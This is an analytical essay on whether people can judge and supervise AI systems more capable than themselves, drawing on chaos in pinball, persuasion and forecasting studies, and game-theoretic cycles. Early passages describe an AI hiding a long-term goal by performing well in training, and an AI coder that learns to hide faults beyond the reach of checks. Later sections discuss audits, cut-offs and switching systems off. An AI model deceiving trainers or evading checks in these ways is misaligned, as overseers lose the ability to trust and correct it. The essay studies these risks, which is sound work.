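One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI system needs only one long plan that people can't match, so the essay would have to rule out every such plan. Another rejected the way it sorts jobs, arguing that scientists may follow a research programme for decades, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

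Other readers doubted that developers could be sure of building systems with only short-term goals. Suppose a system in training happens to have a long-term goal. It can serve that goal by doing well at whatever its trainers reward, because training will then leave the goal unchanged. It would behave just like a system whose only goal was to do the task. The reader who made this argument called it speculative, and guessed there was a 25% chance that such behavior would become a serious problem that simple fixes wouldn't solve.

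One of the essay's authors replied that their argument would fail only if nearly every powerful system hid its aims in this way, because otherwise people would have powerful short-term systems to help them. The reader answered that people might be unable to tell which systems those were.

The same reader described how correcting a system could make matters worse. Suppose an AI that writes software sometimes hides its faults, and its developers train it not to each time they catch it. They will get rid of systems that hide faults badly. The systems that remain may be honest, or they may hide faults for longer than anyone keeps checking.

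Another objection is that parts of the future are predictable despite chaos. Money and technology accumulate, and a company with more of both will probably do better whatever happens. Barak replied that fairly simple rules capture the predictable part of the future. Even if he is right, one side may be much better at following those rules.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly chaos makes a simple system unpredictable. The system is a ball that bounces without friction between three round posts. Each post has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between posts is 5 cm.

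Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. The two paths meet the curved post at slightly different places, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least *d*/R, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the 5 cm to the next post, the paths are at least

L × 2*d*/R = 5*d*

apart. After *n* bounces the distance is at least 5^*n* × *d*. If *d* is the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, the paths are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. One path may then hit the middle of a post that the other misses completely. Quantum mechanics rules out a much more precise start, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. So no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces.

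Better instruments help only a little. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces. By the same formula, measuring it a thousand times more precisely would let them predict only about four more bounces.

But a player who can act again after each bounce doesn't need to predict 12 bounces ahead. Suppose he can see the ball's position to within a millimetre and nudge it accurately after every bounce. The error grows to about 5 mm by the next post, where he measures again and corrects it. He could keep the ball between the posts for an hour without knowing where it would be a minute later.

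Nobody can steer a real pinball between the posts like this, but good players can avoid having to predict its path far ahead by staying away from the chaotic parts of the table. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim for a ramp that scores well and brings the ball back, and then repeat the shot.

A serious weakness in Barak and Edelman's argument is that an AI system could do well over ten years without a ten-year forecast if it noticed changes sooner than people and responded to them a little better. For example, a firm that grows 0.1% a week faster than a rival that starts at the same size will be about 68% larger after ten years.

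People supervising an AI can correct course as they go, as a pinball player does. They don't have to judge a ten-year plan in advance if they can check its progress every month. This works only if they notice problems in time and the steps they approve are reversible.

### How much room is there above people?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that games give people the wrong idea about superior AI, because few real tasks expose human limits as badly as chess does. Machines win at chess largely because they calculate faster, and most work doesn't depend on fast calculation. In slides that the World Bank published, Narayanan lists what limits people in different tasks: computation in chess, knowledge in medical research, and what he calls intrinsic limits in writing.

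Some tasks also have a high irreducible error, which nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. If the best possible forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.15 on a set of questions, and a good human team got 0.16, no machine could beat the team by more than 0.01 on average. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

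In a 2025 short story, Yudkowsky attacks the idea that skilled people are near the top. The main character, Mr Humman, plays chess in a small town and believes that everyone who has learned the game's main ideas belongs to the same top tier. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting international master. Under the Elo formula, that would make him only about 70 points weaker than the master. He loses, blames luck, and offers to become the master's partner because he thinks two players must be better than one.

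Humman makes a mistake that any weaker judge could make. He can see that the master moves faster and plays three games at once, but he can't see that the master's moves are better, because he doesn't notice the problems they cause him. He can't think of anything the master knows that he doesn't, so he concludes there is nothing more to know. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake about AI. A human brain has to be small enough to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, so it would be surprising if nothing could think much better.

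Yudkowsky wrote both sides of this conversation, so it can't show how often real experts reason like Humman, whom some readers found a caricature. The odds games show that chess can be played much better than grandmasters play it. But Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that much better minds are possible and still argue that such minds would gain little where luck largely decides the result. How much they would gain has to be measured task by task, and in 2026 researchers published large tests of persuasion and forecasting.

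### Debating champions against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A person or an AI system then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they rated their agreement again. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

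The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, relative to the comparison group, and how much further AI moved it. The last row comes from a second experiment.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
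| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had favourable conditions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance. The highest estimated effect for any person in the two experiments was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's.

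The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. In the first experiment it averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

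This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are near the limit of persuasion, and it is a case outside chess where speed or volume mattered a great deal. But it doesn't refute their exact prediction, which was about people acting against their own interests. People give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Those donors did give something up, but many people are happy to give to charity, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already said about an earlier test.

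A supervisor can apply the finding about length and speed by limiting how much an AI adviser writes, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did with the critics in their mathematics experiment. This would be only a partial defence, because the limited AI was still as persuasive as coached debating champions. The persuasion experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether the new opinions were better founded, so they don't show how easily AI could talk a reviewer into approving bad work.

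### An AI system wins a forecasting cup

AI systems have also caught up with good human forecasters, sooner than one prominent projection suggested. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters, the top forecasters whom Tetlock and Mellers first identified in their tournament.

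On 5 September, an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The contest had hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

These placings don't show a gap like the one in chess, where no person would come near the top five in a contest with engines. Luck also has a large effect on the results of a single season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent cups to exhibition matches rather than treating them as strict tests of who is better.

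The same forecaster thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that its speed more than makes up for this. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's election board. A human forecaster without time for such research has to rely on judgement. As in the persuasion experiments, AI gains a lot from handling more information, even on tasks that don't seem to need speed.

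*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, that claim is stronger than the results support. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do *meaningfully* better than trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, and AI matching individual forecasters is consistent with that. They also left open how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, so even a small AI lead might not refute the prediction, though a large and lasting lead over well-equipped teams would.

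Strategy also needs conditional forecasts. Most contest questions ask what will happen, such as whether a party will win an election, but a strategist needs to know what would happen if he cut taxes and if he didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the paper thought AI was still behind the best people. Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the two possibilities happens.

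Some organisations already use AI much as Barak and Edelman's human-led firm would. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for new regulation in its industry and has also worked for the British government.

### Contests with no single ranking

In chess, if Anna usually beats Ben and Ben usually beats Carla, Anna will probably beat Carla. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order, since each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. Calling a system superior means something different depending on whether wider affairs are more like chess or rock-paper-scissors.

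Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied nine games that people play, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a tiny version of Go. For most of them, they created about 1,000 programs of widely different strengths and worked out which beat which. They found many cycles like rock-paper-scissors among programs of middling strength, but far fewer among the strongest and among the weakest (some of which were trying to lose). If strength is drawn as height and cycles as width, each game looks like a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of games from two chess websites.

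Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that a cycle in Go can contain at least 2^1000 strategies. Two programs can use their early moves as a code to signal which strategy each is following, and each can then win or lose on purpose, depending on which opponent it has met. These would be poor strategies, which is why such cycles belong in the middle of the spinning top.

Differences of style matter most among moderate players, while skill matters more at the highest levels. This pattern supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument with Mr Humman, but it does not hold for every contest. One exception is Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.

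Suppose two players each divide six soldiers among three battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Sending 3, 3 and 0 beats 2, 2 and 2 by winning the first two battlefields. Sending 4, 1 and 1 beats 3, 3 and 0 by winning the first and third. But 2, 2 and 2 beats 4, 1 and 1 by winning the second and third. A player who always uses the same division will lose to anyone who knows it, so players have to vary their choices unpredictably. In Czarnecki and colleagues' analysis, the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing at higher levels of play.

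A judge can't rate a single Blotto move the way an engine rates a chess move, because whether sending 3, 3 and 0 is good depends on what the opponent chooses. The judge would have to search many of the system's choices for a pattern that an opponent could exploit. If parts of business or war resemble Blotto, some of a superior system's best moves will be arbitrary, and so will look arbitrary to a judge.

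Even a strong program in a game of skill can be part of a cycle. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the program that uses the ring attack, and that program beats KataGo.

### Tests in business and negotiation

Negotiation games and simulated businesses are closer to ordinary strategy than chess is. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then write their orders in secret. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. In 2025 the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which an AI model orders stock and sets prices for a simulated vending machine over many months. The best model made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but in some runs it lost track of deliveries and the business failed. Both tests used older systems, so they are more useful as examples of how to test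 long-term strategy than as evidence of what AI can do today.

Prediction markets use real money. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it doesn't show what a typical AI trader earns. These markets also let traders make many separate bets, whereas a chief executive may have to stick to one plan for years.

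A better experiment, based on Barak and Edelman's two firms, would give the same simulated company to people with AI advisers, to an AI system alone, and to an AI system whose major decisions a person could veto. Researchers could vary the length of the simulation from a month to ten years. If Barak and Edelman are right, the AI system's lead over the assisted people should level off or shrink as the simulation gets longer. Counting the good decisions that people vetoed and the bad ones they approved would also show how well they judged the system's moves.

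### Feedback, secrecy and the chance to stop

For a judge, the main differences between chess and wider affairs are these:

| | Chess | Business, politics or war |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Both sides know them all | Nobody knows them all, and some can change |
| Feedback | A clear result within hours | Often unclear, and may take years |
| Hidden information | None on the board | Rivals' plans and perhaps the system's own aims |
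| Tools | People normally play unaided | People can use AI and consult others |
| Stopping play | A player who stops loses | People can often delay, refuse or switch the system off |

Slow feedback holds back AI systems as well as people. AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games, but no system can get that much practice running a real company. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes Narayanan's view that many systems can learn only from failures in real use. Developers have to wait for those failures, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

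It also makes a system harder to judge by its record. Suppose an adviser gets 55% of yes-or-no decisions right, while a coin flip would get 50%. It takes nearly 800 decisions to have a good chance of telling the adviser from the coin. An engine can play that many games in a day, but a company may take decades to make that many major decisions. A supervisor will therefore often have to judge a plan by the reasons given for it, and may be unable to test some of them.

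Hidden information can help either side. A system that handles a company's email may know things its supervisor doesn't. But the supervisor can also keep secrets, such as which transactions he will audit, so the system takes a bigger risk if it cheats.

A supervisor can often refuse a plan without showing what is wrong with it, whereas a chess player has to reply to a move before his time runs out, even if he can't judge it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, automatic cut-offs, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse. People can use most of these safeguards without understanding the system's strategy. For example, if a system can't make payments itself, a plan that needs money can't go ahead until someone else agrees to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that he would start approving actions without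 checking them or that the system would lose out to less careful rivals.

The option of stopping an AI system gives less protection when stopping it would do more harm. A hospital can switch off an AI scheduling system for a day and go back to paper, but a government at war may not be able to switch off the system that directs its air defences, even if nobody understands what that system is doing.
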